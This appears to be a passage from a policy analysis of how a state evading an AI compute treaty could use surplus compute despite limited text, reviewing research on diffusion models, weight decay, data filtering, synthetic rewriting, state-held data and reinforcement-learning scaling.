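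*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* compared 100 diffusion models with 100 autoregressive models, trained on 25 million to 100 million unique tokens. After the single-epoch run that scaling laws recommend for 100 million tokens, the diffusion model's loss was 10.65, far worse than the autoregressive model's 7.07. But the best autoregressive model stopped improving after about 50 epochs, at a loss of 3.71, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs. Repeated tokens lost value more slowly for diffusion models, with a fitted decay constant (R*) of about 500, compared with 31 for autoregressive models. For diffusion models, repeated text was nearly as good as fresh text for up to 100 epochs.

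Ni and colleagues predicted from their scaling experiments that a diffusion model with 10 billion parameters could train on a trillion tokens for about 1,100 epochs before its loss started to rise. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a diffusion model trained on 500 million unique tokens performed about as well as an ordinary model trained on 1.5 billion. In the paper's largest test, a diffusion model and an ordinary model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, trained for about 150 epochs on 10 billion tokens, mostly Python code. The diffusion model overtook the ordinary one on programming tests.

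The extra exercises take a lot of compute. According to an estimate in the paper reporting that test, diffusion models need at least 100 times as much training compute as ordinary models to reach their best performance. They also take more compute to run. With one step per token, a diffusion model uses 16 times as many operations as an ordinary model to write 16 tokens, and 4,700 times as many to write 4,096. It can do much of this work in parallel and can use fewer steps, so the difference in speed is smaller.

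*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* gives a formula for the compute at which the best diffusion model draws level with the best ordinary one:

C ≈ 192 × U^2.17

For 100 million tokens, the crossover comes at about 16,000 times C*. Because the exponent is greater than two, the multiple rises with the amount of text, to almost 90,000 for 1.8 trillion tokens. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would take about 13 years to reach that point. The Python models crossed over much sooner, at no more than about 500 times C*, but that test gave the ordinary model the same size and number of epochs as the diffusion model. A competent developer would have trained the ordinary model for fewer epochs or regularised it more strongly.

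### Whether ordinary models can match diffusion

These comparisons used a weight decay of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues had found far too weak for ordinary models trained on repeated text. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with both settings, training models with 257 million parameters on 100 million unique tokens.

| Weight decay | Ordinary model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Usual (0.1) | 3.88 | 3.60 |
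| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Strong weight decay helped both models and removed diffusion's advantage. The ordinary model's small lead in the second row means little, because a diffusion model's reported loss is an upper bound on its true loss. The two kinds of model were also comparable at 140 million and 664 million parameters.

*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It attributes most of diffusion's data efficiency to randomly removing tokens and finds that ordinary models do as well or better with dropout and weight decay.

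Supporters of diffusion had anticipated part of this objection. Ni and colleagues masked the inputs of ordinary models and tried dropout at rates from 10% to 90%. Both helped, but neither brought ordinary models level with diffusion. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* found no benefit from masking or from dropout in the attention layers. It did find that an ordinary model came close to diffusion when it learned to predict the text in 16 different orders, which suggests that varying the order matters. Neither study raised weight decay well above 0.1 in these tests, so the evidence from Xu and colleagues is stronger on the point in dispute. However, Xu and colleagues used small models, and nobody has yet repeated the larger Python comparison with a well-regularised ordinary model.

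Diffusion would therefore take a cheating state a lot of extra compute, for a benefit that stronger weight decay mostly provides without any. Part of the idea can be applied to ordinary models with less extra compute. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models on each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens masked, which roughly doubles the compute per step. With 200 million to 400 million tokens of text and strong weight decay already in use, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

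Masking helped most when the model was very large relative to its data. With 100 million tokens, it lowered the loss by 0.03 at 1.4 billion parameters and by 0.006 at 72 million. Even the smaller model had 0.7 parameters per unique token, more than four times the ratio in the tenfold example. A state with a tenfold surplus over C* should therefore expect less than the 1.3-fold gain, and might do better to spend the doubled compute on a larger model or another epoch.

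## Using compute to enlarge the supply of training data

The training methods described so far take the amount of text as fixed, but a state with spare compute could also try to increase it. It could train on text that developers normally discard, have a model rewrite the text it already has, or have a stronger model write more. It could also use records and messages that no other developer can use. C*, the compute of the largest training run possible without repeating text, grows with the square of the supply, so doubling the useful text quadruples C*. But much of the text a state could add is less useful than the text it already has, and some is almost useless.

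### Text that filters discard

The RefinedWeb rules keep only 13% of DCLM-Pool, so the discarded text would be a large reserve of training data if models could learn from it. Mohri and colleagues tested this on a random sample of 670 million tokens. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on the whole sample and on five filtered versions of it, for as many passes as helped. The smallest model showed no sign of ever doing better on the whole sample than on the more loosely filtered versions. Models of 330 million parameters or more did better on the whole sample than on any filtered version after enough training.

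Their explanation is that a large model has room to learn from poor text without disturbing what it learns from good text. In a harsher test, they added web pages with the words in random order. A 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with these pages than without them, except when the shuffled pages outnumbered the original text eight to one. Shuffled pages still show which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris". False statements are more dangerous, because a model trained repeatedly on the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it. In a brief check on four school and university subjects, web pages that supported the right answer to a test question outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one.

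Training on unfiltered text beats training on filtered text only with an enormous amount of compute. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered text gave better results after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. In each sample, that took 1,200 to 1,800 times C* for the filtered text. For the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that unfiltered text would overtake filtered text near 10^30 FLOP. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would need about 160 years to do that much computation, so no covert project of the expected size would benefit from dropping its filters altogether.

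Loosening them is more realistic, and the law that Liu and colleagues propose in *InfoLaw* helps to price it because it treats quality and repetition together. They sorted their corpus into six groups by quality score, numbered from 0 (the best) to 5, and defined the information a model gains from training as

information = Σ f_d · M_d · log K · (1 − e^(−λR_d / log K))

M_d is the number of unique tokens from group d, R_d the average number of times the model sees each, and K the total number of training tokens. λ rises slowly with model size. The value of a fresh token, f_d, falls with each step down in quality, at a fitted rate of f_d = e^(−0.922d). The loss falls as a small power of the information. Liu and colleagues fitted the law to 27 runs with models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, then used it to predict the results of unseen mixtures and of models with up to 7 billion parameters,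 with an average error of 0.15%.

The fitted values imply that most of the useful information is in a small part of the corpus. The last column of the table shows each group's size multiplied by the value of its tokens.

| Quality group | Share of tokens | Value of a fresh token | Share of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 5% | 1.00 | 31% |
| Next 15% | 15% | 0.40 | 37% |
| 20% to 40% | 20% | 0.16 | 20% |
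| 40% to 60% | 20% | 0.06 | 8% |
| 60% to 80% | 20% | 0.03 | 3% |
| Bottom 20% | 20% | 0.01 | 1% |

A state that had used only the top 20% could get five times as many tokens by using everything. This would raise C* 25-fold if supply is measured in tokens, but would only roughly double it if supply is measured in information, which would rise by less than half. A state that already used the top 40% would gain only about 30%. The figure for the bottom group is an extrapolation, since no experiment used that text. *InfoLaw* also calculates its "loss" from accuracy on five question-answering tests, which probably favours educational text.

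Even so, the best mixture becomes less selective as runs grow. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 500 billion source tokens, the top 5% makes up 55% of the best mixture under the law when training lasts for 300 billion tokens, and 40% when it lasts for a trillion. The third group's share rises from almost nothing to 21%.

A developer can also keep the weaker text and label it as weak. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a judge model score documents from 1 to 5 and put a quality label at the start of each document during training. At test time, they gave the model a label for the quality they wanted. On mathematics and code, this method matched the performance of ordinary training while using up to 2.8 times less compute, including the compute for scoring.

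The same study found that when a filter is too strict, further training can make results worse. Cui and colleagues continued training a 7.5-billion-parameter model on a mathematical corpus of about 5.9 billion tokens, keeping documents with either the top score, the top two scores or the top three. With only the top score, results on two mathematics tests began to fall past about 10^21 FLOP, or some 22 billion tokens of training, which meant many passes over a small set. Results with the two larger sets kept improving. The experiment used one model and one narrow corpus, so 10^21 FLOP is not a general threshold, but the pattern agrees with *InfoLaw*.

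Quality scores can also be wrong. On code, asking for "high" quality gave worse results than asking for "medium-low". Cui and colleagues suspect that their scoring rules, which they wrote for prose, gave high scores to tidy but formulaic programs.

### Filling the gap with code

Muennighoff and colleagues tried to make up for missing prose with Python code. They trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens and replaced more and more of the prose with code. Average scores on 19 language tasks did not fall until code made up more than half of the data. Scores on two of the tasks, one of which tests reasoning, jumped as soon as the mixture contained any code. Adding code could therefore double the supply of training tokens. Four passes over the same text also did almost no harm, so they expected the two methods together to provide eight times as many training tokens with little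 loss of quality.

A state with a modern corpus already has most of the gain from adding code. The Nvidia dataset used to train Cui and colleagues' models, for example, already combines web pages with mathematics and code. Using code to double a dataset of 33 trillion tokens would take another 33 trillion tokens, and code is one of the first kinds of text to run short. Code also tolerates fewer training passes than prose. An analyst should count code once, as part of the state's unique tokens, and apply no further multiplier.

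### Rewriting text the state already has

A model can restate a document's facts in new words or in another form, such as a table, a tutorial or a set of questions and answers. Training on these versions should delay overfitting, because memorising the exact wording of one does little to help a model predict another.

The best test for a data-poor state uses a rewriting model trained on little besides the state's own text. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, using 5 billion tokens of educational web text. For each model size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, they trained a rewriter of the same size with a single pass over that text. They then used 1,000 examples from a stronger model to teach it to follow rewriting instructions. The rewriter turned each document into a mathematical explanation,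 a list of frequently asked questions, a table or a tutorial.

Their scaling law adds two terms to the Chinchilla formula. With w as the share of training tokens that are rewrites and U as the number of unique original tokens, it reads

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(w) + P(1 − w)^s · [(1 − w)D/U − 1]

The last term is a penalty for repeating the original text, adapted from Lovelace and colleagues, and it is zero if there are no repeats. E(w) replaces the constant floor of the Chinchilla law, because a model trained mostly on rewrites learns a somewhat different kind of language from the one that the test measures. The total compute is

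C = 6ND + 4N_r·wD

where N_r is the size of the rewriter. It spends about two operations per parameter on each token it reads and two on each token it writes.

With original text alone, the 3-billion-parameter model got worse after three passes. Three passes take about 36 times C*, which is almost exactly the limit of useful repetition under Chai and Xiong's formula. With rewrites, the loss was still falling slowly at the largest budget, equal to 24 passes or about 290 times C*. Rewriting therefore extended the useful range of compute at least eightfold.

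The best share of rewrites rose from 13% of training tokens at the smallest budget to 71% at the largest. The cost formula implies that the best run at the largest budget trained on the original text about five times, and on nearly 12 tokens of rewrites for every original token. About a third of the compute went into producing the rewrites. For answering questions, original text alone remained slightly better up to a budget of six passes, but for mathematics and code, some rewrites helped at every budget.

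Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, went further by training the rewriter during the main run. Whenever the main model stopped improving, they used reinforcement learning to train the rewriter to produce text that was well written, faithful to its source and useful to the model at that stage. They compared the result with plain repetition and with fresh text. The table gives the amount of fresh text that would have produced the same average score on nine tests.

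| Parameters | Unique tokens | Value of repetition | Value of rewriting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.4 billion | 2.9 billion | 9.9 billion | 3.4 |
| 400 million | 0.8 billion | 6.6 billion | 34.1 billion | 5.2 |
| 400 million | 1.2 billion | 7.9 billion | 67.6 billion | 8.6 |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 15.5 billion | 57.4 billion | 3.7 |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 21.8 billion | 73.9 billion | 3.4 |

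The largest models even did better than models trained on the same number of fresh tokens, partly because the tests resemble the rewritten text. Most of the tests are sets of questions, much of the rewritten text consists of questions and answers, and the measure of usefulness came from FLAN, a collection of instruction tasks. The 2-billion-parameter model scored 47% on a test of common-sense questions, compared with 42% when trained on fresh text. But on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likely continuation of a passage, rewriting recovered less than half of the gap between repetition and fresh text. The ratios in the table therefore probably overstate the gain in general language ability.

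Rewriting is less valuable when the rewriter makes things up. Before its special training, the rewriter that Yu and Xiong used gave false or unsupported answers in 57% of its question-and-answer texts. After the training, 96% of the texts were faithful. Without that training, the value of rewriting in the second row of the table fell from 34.1 billion fresh tokens to 13.8 billion, about twice the value of repetition.

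A ratio of 3.4 in tokens corresponds to about 12 times as much compute, and a ratio of two to about four times as much. The eightfold extension that Roberts and colleagues measured falls between these two compute figures. As a central estimate, rewriting lets a state use roughly eight times as much compute as repetition alone before more compute stops helping. Strong weight decay also delays overfitting, so its gain overlaps with the gain from rewriting, and an analyst shouldn't multiply the two in full.

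### The cost of rewriting at large scale

A rewriter as large as the model being trained adds two thirds to the compute spent on each rewritten token. A small rewriter adds almost nothing, and several studies have found that small ones are good enough. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), from the AI company Hugging Face, generated over a trillion tokens in controlled tests and found no benefit from making the rewriter larger than 1 billion parameters. Rewriting text as tables, mathematics problems, lists of questions or tutorials worked better than earlier styles. The resulting open dataset, FinePhrase, has 486 billion tokens and took up to 30 times less compute to produce than earlier methods would have. According to Roberts and colleagues, *BeyondWeb* (2025) found that larger rewriters stop helping at about 3 billion parameters.

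For a covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents and 33 trillion tokens, a year-long run at 20 tokens per parameter would need 145 trillion tokens. The project could fill the gap of 112 trillion with rewrites, about 3.4 tokens for each original one. With a 1-billion-parameter rewriter, that would take

4 × 10^9 × 1.12 × 10^14 ≈ 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP

or less than a ten-thousandth of the project's yearly compute. Even an 8-billion-parameter rewriter would use less than a thousandth. Compute would not limit the amount of rewriting. The open question is whether rewrites by a small model still teach anything to a model with trillions of parameters, and the tests with a fixed supply of text stop at 3 billion.

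Qin and colleagues project from smaller experiments that paraphrases stop helping models larger than 7 billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues respond with a 22-billion-parameter model that did better when 32% of its training text was rewrites than when all of it was fresh. But that model had plenty of fresh text, and the model that produced the rewrites had been trained on 11 trillion tokens, so the result does not show whether rewrites would help a state that has run out of fresh text.

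Developers already use rewriting. *From Data to Device* (2026), a report on a German model for mobile phones, describes how the model's developers used Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to rewrite 84 billion tokens that they had judged educationally weak. Models trained only on the resulting 73 billion tokens did about as well as models trained on text that was better to begin with. The method could therefore recover some of the text that filters discard, which matters most in languages with little good text. Patel and Han consider it obvious that the leading laboratories use synthetic data widely, but they did not test whether it can expand a corpus without loss.

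### What a stronger model can add

A model trained on sources the state does not have can pass on some of that knowledge in the text it generates. It can fill in steps that a document leaves out, correct mistakes and supply examples. Many already released models that could do this would remain in circulation under a treaty.

Roberts and colleagues measured the effect in a second set of experiments, where fresh text was plentiful. The rewriter was SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 11 trillion tokens, including special collections of mathematics and code. The new models used 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of SmolLM2's training compute. The table gives the loss in bits per byte on several kinds of text.

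| Test text | Fresh text only | 32% rewrites | SmolLM2 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages (C4) | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| Reddit forums | 1.089 | 1.022 | 1.001 |
| Code in 100 programming languages | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
| Average of 16 sources | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

Nearly all the improvement on code must have come from the teacher, since the educational web pages contained little code. On ordinary web pages, replacing a third of the fresh text with rewrites made no difference. This is encouraging for a state short of text, because it only needs rewrites to be as good as fresh pages. The new model also beat its teacher on 10 of the 16 sources, so a teacher's ability does not strictly limit how good the new model can be.

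The best share of generated text in training data depends on the subject. At 10^22 FLOP, Roberts and colleagues' law puts it at 32% for general text, where it levels off as compute grows. For questions it levels off at 77%, and for mathematics and code it reaches 100%. Training on rewrites alone cut the loss on mathematics from 1.33 to 0.80 bits per byte and the loss on code from 1.04 to 0.53. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), as summarised by Roberts and colleagues, also found in over a thousand training runs that the best mixtures contained about 30% rephrased text and that rephrased text alone did worse than natural text.

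If a teacher model can supply a third of the training data without harm, the supply of general text rises by about half and C* roughly doubles. The gain is smaller when the original text is good. Roberts and colleagues found that rewriting helped less with the carefully filtered DCLM text than with their main corpus.

In specialised fields, the supply can grow much more, but only up to a point. Zeyu Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, extracted concepts from many documents and recombined them into new mathematical training text. Improvement levelled off near 300 billion tokens, and larger models needed fewer tokens to reach that plateau. The generator had 123 billion parameters, so writing that much text would take about 7 × 10^22 FLOP. Developers who comply with the treaty could do this too, since MIRI's draft does not appear to count generating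 text as training. Generated mathematical text therefore improves permitted models as well as covert ones, and gives a cheater little advantage.

Simply asking a model for more text is less useful. *BeyondWeb* compared 20 billion tokens of real text with 10 billion tokens repeated twice and with a mixture of real text and a model's continuations of it. It concluded that only carefully designed generation improves on real data.

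### When model output makes models worse

Training on generated text can also damage a model. If each model learns only from the previous model's output, rare words, facts and styles disappear first, and later models produce increasingly uniform text. Researchers call this model collapse, and Yu and Xiong trace the finding to a 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues.

A simple calculation shows why rare material is vulnerable. Suppose a fact appears once in a corpus of n passages, and a model that has learned the corpus perfectly writes n new ones. The chance that none of them contains the fact is

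(1 − 1/n)^n ≈ e^(−1) ≈ 37%

A second model trained only on the new passages can't recover a fact that they omit. If every generation repeats the process, only about 27% of such facts survive five generations. Real models lose more facts because they favour likely wording. In Yu and Xiong's experiments, text from the untrained rewriter was more predictable than its sources and lacked their long tail of unusual passages.

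The remedy is to keep the original text in every training set. A rare fact then stays available however many rewrites leave it out, and the generated text only has to add variety. In Kim and colleagues' distillation experiments, a student model trained only on generated text did much worse than one that also saw the original. For general text, the best mixtures in the studies above keep some original text. Yu and Xiong also got better results when they added each new batch of rewrites to the earlier ones than when they replaced the earlier ones.

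A state that rewrites its own corpus once or twice and keeps the originals is therefore unlikely to cause model collapse. The greater danger comes from text it collects without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote it. Roberts and colleagues used only web pages from before 2023 to limit the amount of machine-written text, and Mohri and colleagues expect such text to make up a growing share of the web, with unclear effects. The number of web pages may have grown faster since 2023 than the supply of human-written text.

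### Data that a state holds or can compel

A government can use text that no company can collect, such as official records, court files, unpublished research and messages held by companies under its control. States rarely disclose how much they have, so estimates rest mostly on assumptions. The best starting point is Villalobos and colleagues' estimate that internet users have uploaded about 3,100 trillion tokens of text in total. If users everywhere upload about the same amount, a country's share of this text matches its share of the world's internet users.

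The table applies that assumption to countries of two sizes. It assumes 10% to 40% of the text is usable, the range Villalobos and colleagues give for deduplicated web text, and adds that usable text to a corpus of 33 trillion tokens.

| Share of the world's internet users | Text uploaded | Usable text | Increase in C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31 trillion | 3 to 12 trillion | 1.2 to 1.9 times |
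| 20% | 620 trillion | 62 to 248 trillion | 8 to 70 times |

For a very large country, this could add more data than any of the methods above. But the second row is speculative and is better read as an upper bound. It assumes that companies have kept everything, that the state can compel them to hand it over and that none of it is already in the corpus. It also assumes that chat and short posts are as useful as web pages. Private messages are repetitive and full of references that only the people involved understand, so their value per token may be closer to that of the lower groups in *InfoLaw*. If the added data were a tenth as valuable as ordinary text, it would raise C* for the larger country by a factor of 1.4 to 3.

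A book of 100,000 words contains about 133,000 tokens, so scanning ten million such books would yield 1.3 trillion tokens and raise C* for the same corpus by only 8%. Developers can already extract this kind of text, as SKT did with Korean PDF files. Books are valuable for their quality, particularly in a language with little good text online, but they can't supply a run that needs 100 trillion tokens. Government files may run to more pages, but forms and standard letters repeat the same wording, so removing duplicates would eliminate much of the text.

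Even a modest amount of secret state-held text matters for a treaty, because it would help only the state that holds it. Anyone can filter data less strictly or use a model to rewrite existing text, so those methods also help developers who respect the cap. The inspections in MIRI's draft would also give a government a reason to keep sensitive records out of its permitted models. A covert model would face no such inspection, so it could be trained on those records and contain information that no permitted model has.

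## Spending a surplus on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

A state can also spend surplus compute in ways that need little new text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, a checker scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. The attempts serve as training data, so more compute produces more data. The state can also use compute without further training, by letting a finished model reason for longer before it answers, or by generating many answers and keeping the best.

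In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes a group of attempts at each task, often 16. The training program then calculates for each attempt

advantage = its score − the group's average score

and makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that solves a task 1% of the time fails all 16 attempts in 85% of groups, while at a 50% success rate this almost never happens. Reinforcement learning therefore needs tasks near the edge of the model's ability, and a model that can already solve some of them.

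### What this compute has bought

In a joint article with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which is OpenAI's reasoning model o1 run at its highest reasoning setting. Accuracy rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics test. Epoch AI's best guess is that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. By the Chinchilla constants used earlier, adding 10% more compute to a 10^24 FLOP pretraining run would lower the loss by only about 0.002. However, OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o. The comparison also combines the effects of training and longer reasoning, because o1-high reasoned at length before answering.

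DeepSeek's R1-Zero has a known starting model, and its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% after 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that this training used a fifth as much compute as pretraining, while Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, estimate 3.75%, measured in chip-hours.

Pretraining loss does not reflect these gains, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out in making Anthropic's case against using loss as a limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), from a Chinese technology column, gives figures for two more models and says the scores come from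 Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5, which had better pretraining than GPT-4o but no reasoning training, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, while o3 scored 22 points higher. On Epoch AI's original index, the best models without reasoning training have improved by about 6 points a year, so 22 points would be more than three years of progress. Some of o3's gain may come from other improvements OpenAI made between GPT-4o and o3. The table also suggests diminishing returns. The score rose by 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1 but by only 6.5 from o1 to o3, even though, according to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI used more than ten times as much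 reinforcement-learning compute for o3 as for o1.

Effective compute, as defined at the start, is based on pretraining loss. By that measure, o3 has no more effective compute than GPT-4o, so an analyst has to estimate the gain from reinforcement learning separately.

### How performance rises with compute

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200s measuring how reinforcement learning scales. They trained models on about 53,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 1,000 similar ones that they had held back. For a fixed model and set of problems, the share of test problems solved followed an S-shaped curve:

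R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid/C)^B]

R₀ is the share of problems solved at the start, C is the compute spent, and A is the ceiling that the share would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute that yields half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In the longest run, a model with 8 billion parameters trained for 100,000 chip-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. Its fitted values were 64.5% for A, 1.70 for B and about 10,900 chip-hours for C_mid. A power law, the usual form for pretraining, would have predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

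The value of a surplus depends on where the permitted run stops on this curve.

| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 13% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 87% |
| 10 | 98% |
| 100 | 99.96% |

Using ten times the permitted compute captures nearly all of the remaining gain if the permitted run stops at C_mid, but adds only about 2% of the total gain if the permitted run is already at ten times C_mid.

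MIRI's draft limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP. The longest run took 7,400 steps, each with 2,048 attempts of up to 14,000 tokens. A token takes about eight operations per parameter, two to write it and six to learn from it, so the run used at most about

7,400 × 2,048 × 14,000 × 8 × (8 × 10^9) ≈ 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP

On a fixed set of problems, developers who obey the treaty can get most of the benefit. For the 91-billion-parameter permitted model in the harsh example at the start, the same number of steps would take about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer would have to stop early to stay within the limit, but would still get about 95% of the possible gain if the curve had the same shape.

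Reinforcement learning also uses chips inefficiently, because generating an attempt one token at a time leaves much of a chip idle. The longest run averaged less than 4 × 10^13 operations a second per chip, under a tenth of the speed assumed earlier for an H100 in pretraining. At that rate, 10,000 hidden chips would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. That is still 120 times MIRI's post-training limit, and a well-engineered project could probably get more computation from each chip.

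Later studies make the shape of the curve less certain. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models to play chess and found that most of their runs were too short to reveal a ceiling, so they used a straight line instead of an S-curve. On that line, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, derived both the S-curve and the straight line as approximations to the same process, and found that how reliable the predictions were depended on the training tasks and the subject of the test. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate predictions over a hundredfold range of compute, but only for agents in two computer games. The S-curve and the straight line give similar predictions in the middle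 of the curve but differ for very large surpluses, where the straight line predicts a larger gain for the cheater.

### What sets the ceiling

The ceiling is specific to the model, training method and set of problems. The table gives the ceilings Khatri and colleagues fitted after changing one part of their standard method. Repeating the standard run moved its ceiling by up to 1.5 points, so smaller differences are weak evidence that a change affected the ceiling.

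| Change to the standard method | Ceiling | C_mid (chip-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| None (8 billion parameters, 14,000 tokens per attempt, 768 attempts per step) | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| 32 attempts per problem instead of 16, same total | 59.5% | 2,936 |
| 2,048 attempts per step | 64.5% | 10,909 |
| 32,000 tokens per attempt | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| Larger sparse model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 |

Larger batches and longer attempts raised the performance ceiling but needed about four times as much compute to get halfway to it. A state with surplus compute could use them to get past the plateau of the permitted run. Using a larger model helped most. The larger model, Scout, overtook the smaller model's final result after a sixth of the chip-hours.

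Some improvements took no extra compute. In an earlier version of the method, calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The choice of formula for adjusting the parameters also mattered. A state with less skilled engineers could therefore use a large compute surplus and still end up with a weaker model than a permitted developer with a better method.

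### Whether tasks run short

In reinforcement learning, the scarce data are scored tasks, which can be reused much more than text can. In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues went through the problems about 18 times, apart from those dropped once the model had mastered them, and scores on held-back problems kept rising. Each time the model returns to a problem, it has changed and makes new attempts, so there is no fixed answer text to memorise. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), Tan, Geng and colleagues tested reuse directly on mathematics by keeping the total amount of training fixed while using smaller and smaller sets of problems. Performance depended mainly on the total amount of training, and moderate reuse did little harm.

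Heavy reuse of training problems has drawbacks. *Prompt replay* (2026) describes a method that returns more often to problems the model solves about half the time. The model learned faster at first, but with aggressive reuse it could level off sooner and ended no better than with ordinary training.

Models also learn more from new tasks than from further attempts at old ones. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 4 billion to 14 billion parameters to use tools, write software and operate websites. The study varied the number of environments (each with its own tools, rules and checker), the number of tasks, and the number of attempts per task. Error, measured as the negative logarithm of the success rate, fell towards a floor following a power law in each quantity. The table shows the exponents for an 8-billion-parameter model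 on mathematics and code, and the fall they imply in avoidable error, the part above the floor.

| Increased tenfold | Exponent | Fall in avoidable error |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at each task | 0.11 | 22% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 45% |
| Environments | 0.41 | 61% |

Real variety mattered most, and the order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, method and subject. Adding unfamiliar software projects, applications or websites had an exponent of 0.44, compared with 0.07 for adding new content within the same project. When there were few environments, adding tasks brought almost no gain.

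The law of He and colleagues also gives the best way to divide a larger budget. With a hundredfold increase in compute, the best division uses about 4.8 times as many environments, 3.5 times as many tasks, 1.8 times as many attempts per task and a model 3.3 times larger. In pretraining, the same increase would require ten times as much text. The need for varied tasks therefore grows more slowly than the need for text, at least at the scale of these experiments.

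A covert project could still need more tasks than existing sets contain. In a year, 10,000 chips could supply 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the project used all of it to train a 91-billion-parameter model, with 16 attempts of 14,000 tokens at each problem on each of 18 passes, it would need about 4 million problems, almost 80 times as many as Khatri and colleagues had. The law of He and colleagues implies a smaller increase, to about 330,000 problems, if the number of environments also grew tenfold. Longer tasks would also reduce the number needed. If each attempt took a million tokens, which is plausible for large software jobs, 57,000 tasks would use up the year's compute.

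### Generating tasks automatically

Developers already produce tasks by the thousand with little human work. *AgentMercury* (2026) describes 43,300 generated business tasks, of which a reinforcement-learning run used only 3,200. *CodeMidas* (2026) turned existing code into 5,545 programming tasks. Training on all of them worked better than training on random subsets of 1,000 or 3,000, or on about 8,000 tasks that had not been checked for quality.

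New environments can restart stalled progress. *RLVE* (2025) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original tasks and trained it on 400 new environments that generate problems and check the answers automatically. The model's average score on six reasoning tests rose more than it did with continued training on the original tasks. The earlier plateau was therefore partly due to the tasks rather than the model.

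Generated tasks can also be as useful as real ones. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared 25,000 real programming-contest problems with 20,000 generated problems of four types. The generated set gave better results on tests in mathematics, which was outside the training subject, and also raised the chance of solving a programming problem within ten attempts.

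It is harder to tell whether automatic generation can keep up with a model that is already very capable. *Endless Terminals* (2026) trained models on generated command-line tasks and reports steady gains, but it first discarded about half of the candidates because o3 failed all 16 attempts at them. This filter removes broken tasks, but also any valid task that is too hard for o3. It takes little compute, since even with half of the candidates discarded, each accepted task requires only about 32 attempts, compared with the 288 that the project above would make on it during training.

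Making existing tasks harder may help with this. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) automatically added interdependent steps to tasks. On one set of tasks, this lowered Claude Opus 5's success rate from 87% to 29% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 83% to 6%. Models trained on successful solutions to the harder tasks improved by about 10 points more than models trained on solutions to the originals. That experiment used imitation, so it does not show how much models would gain from reinforcement learning on the harder tasks.

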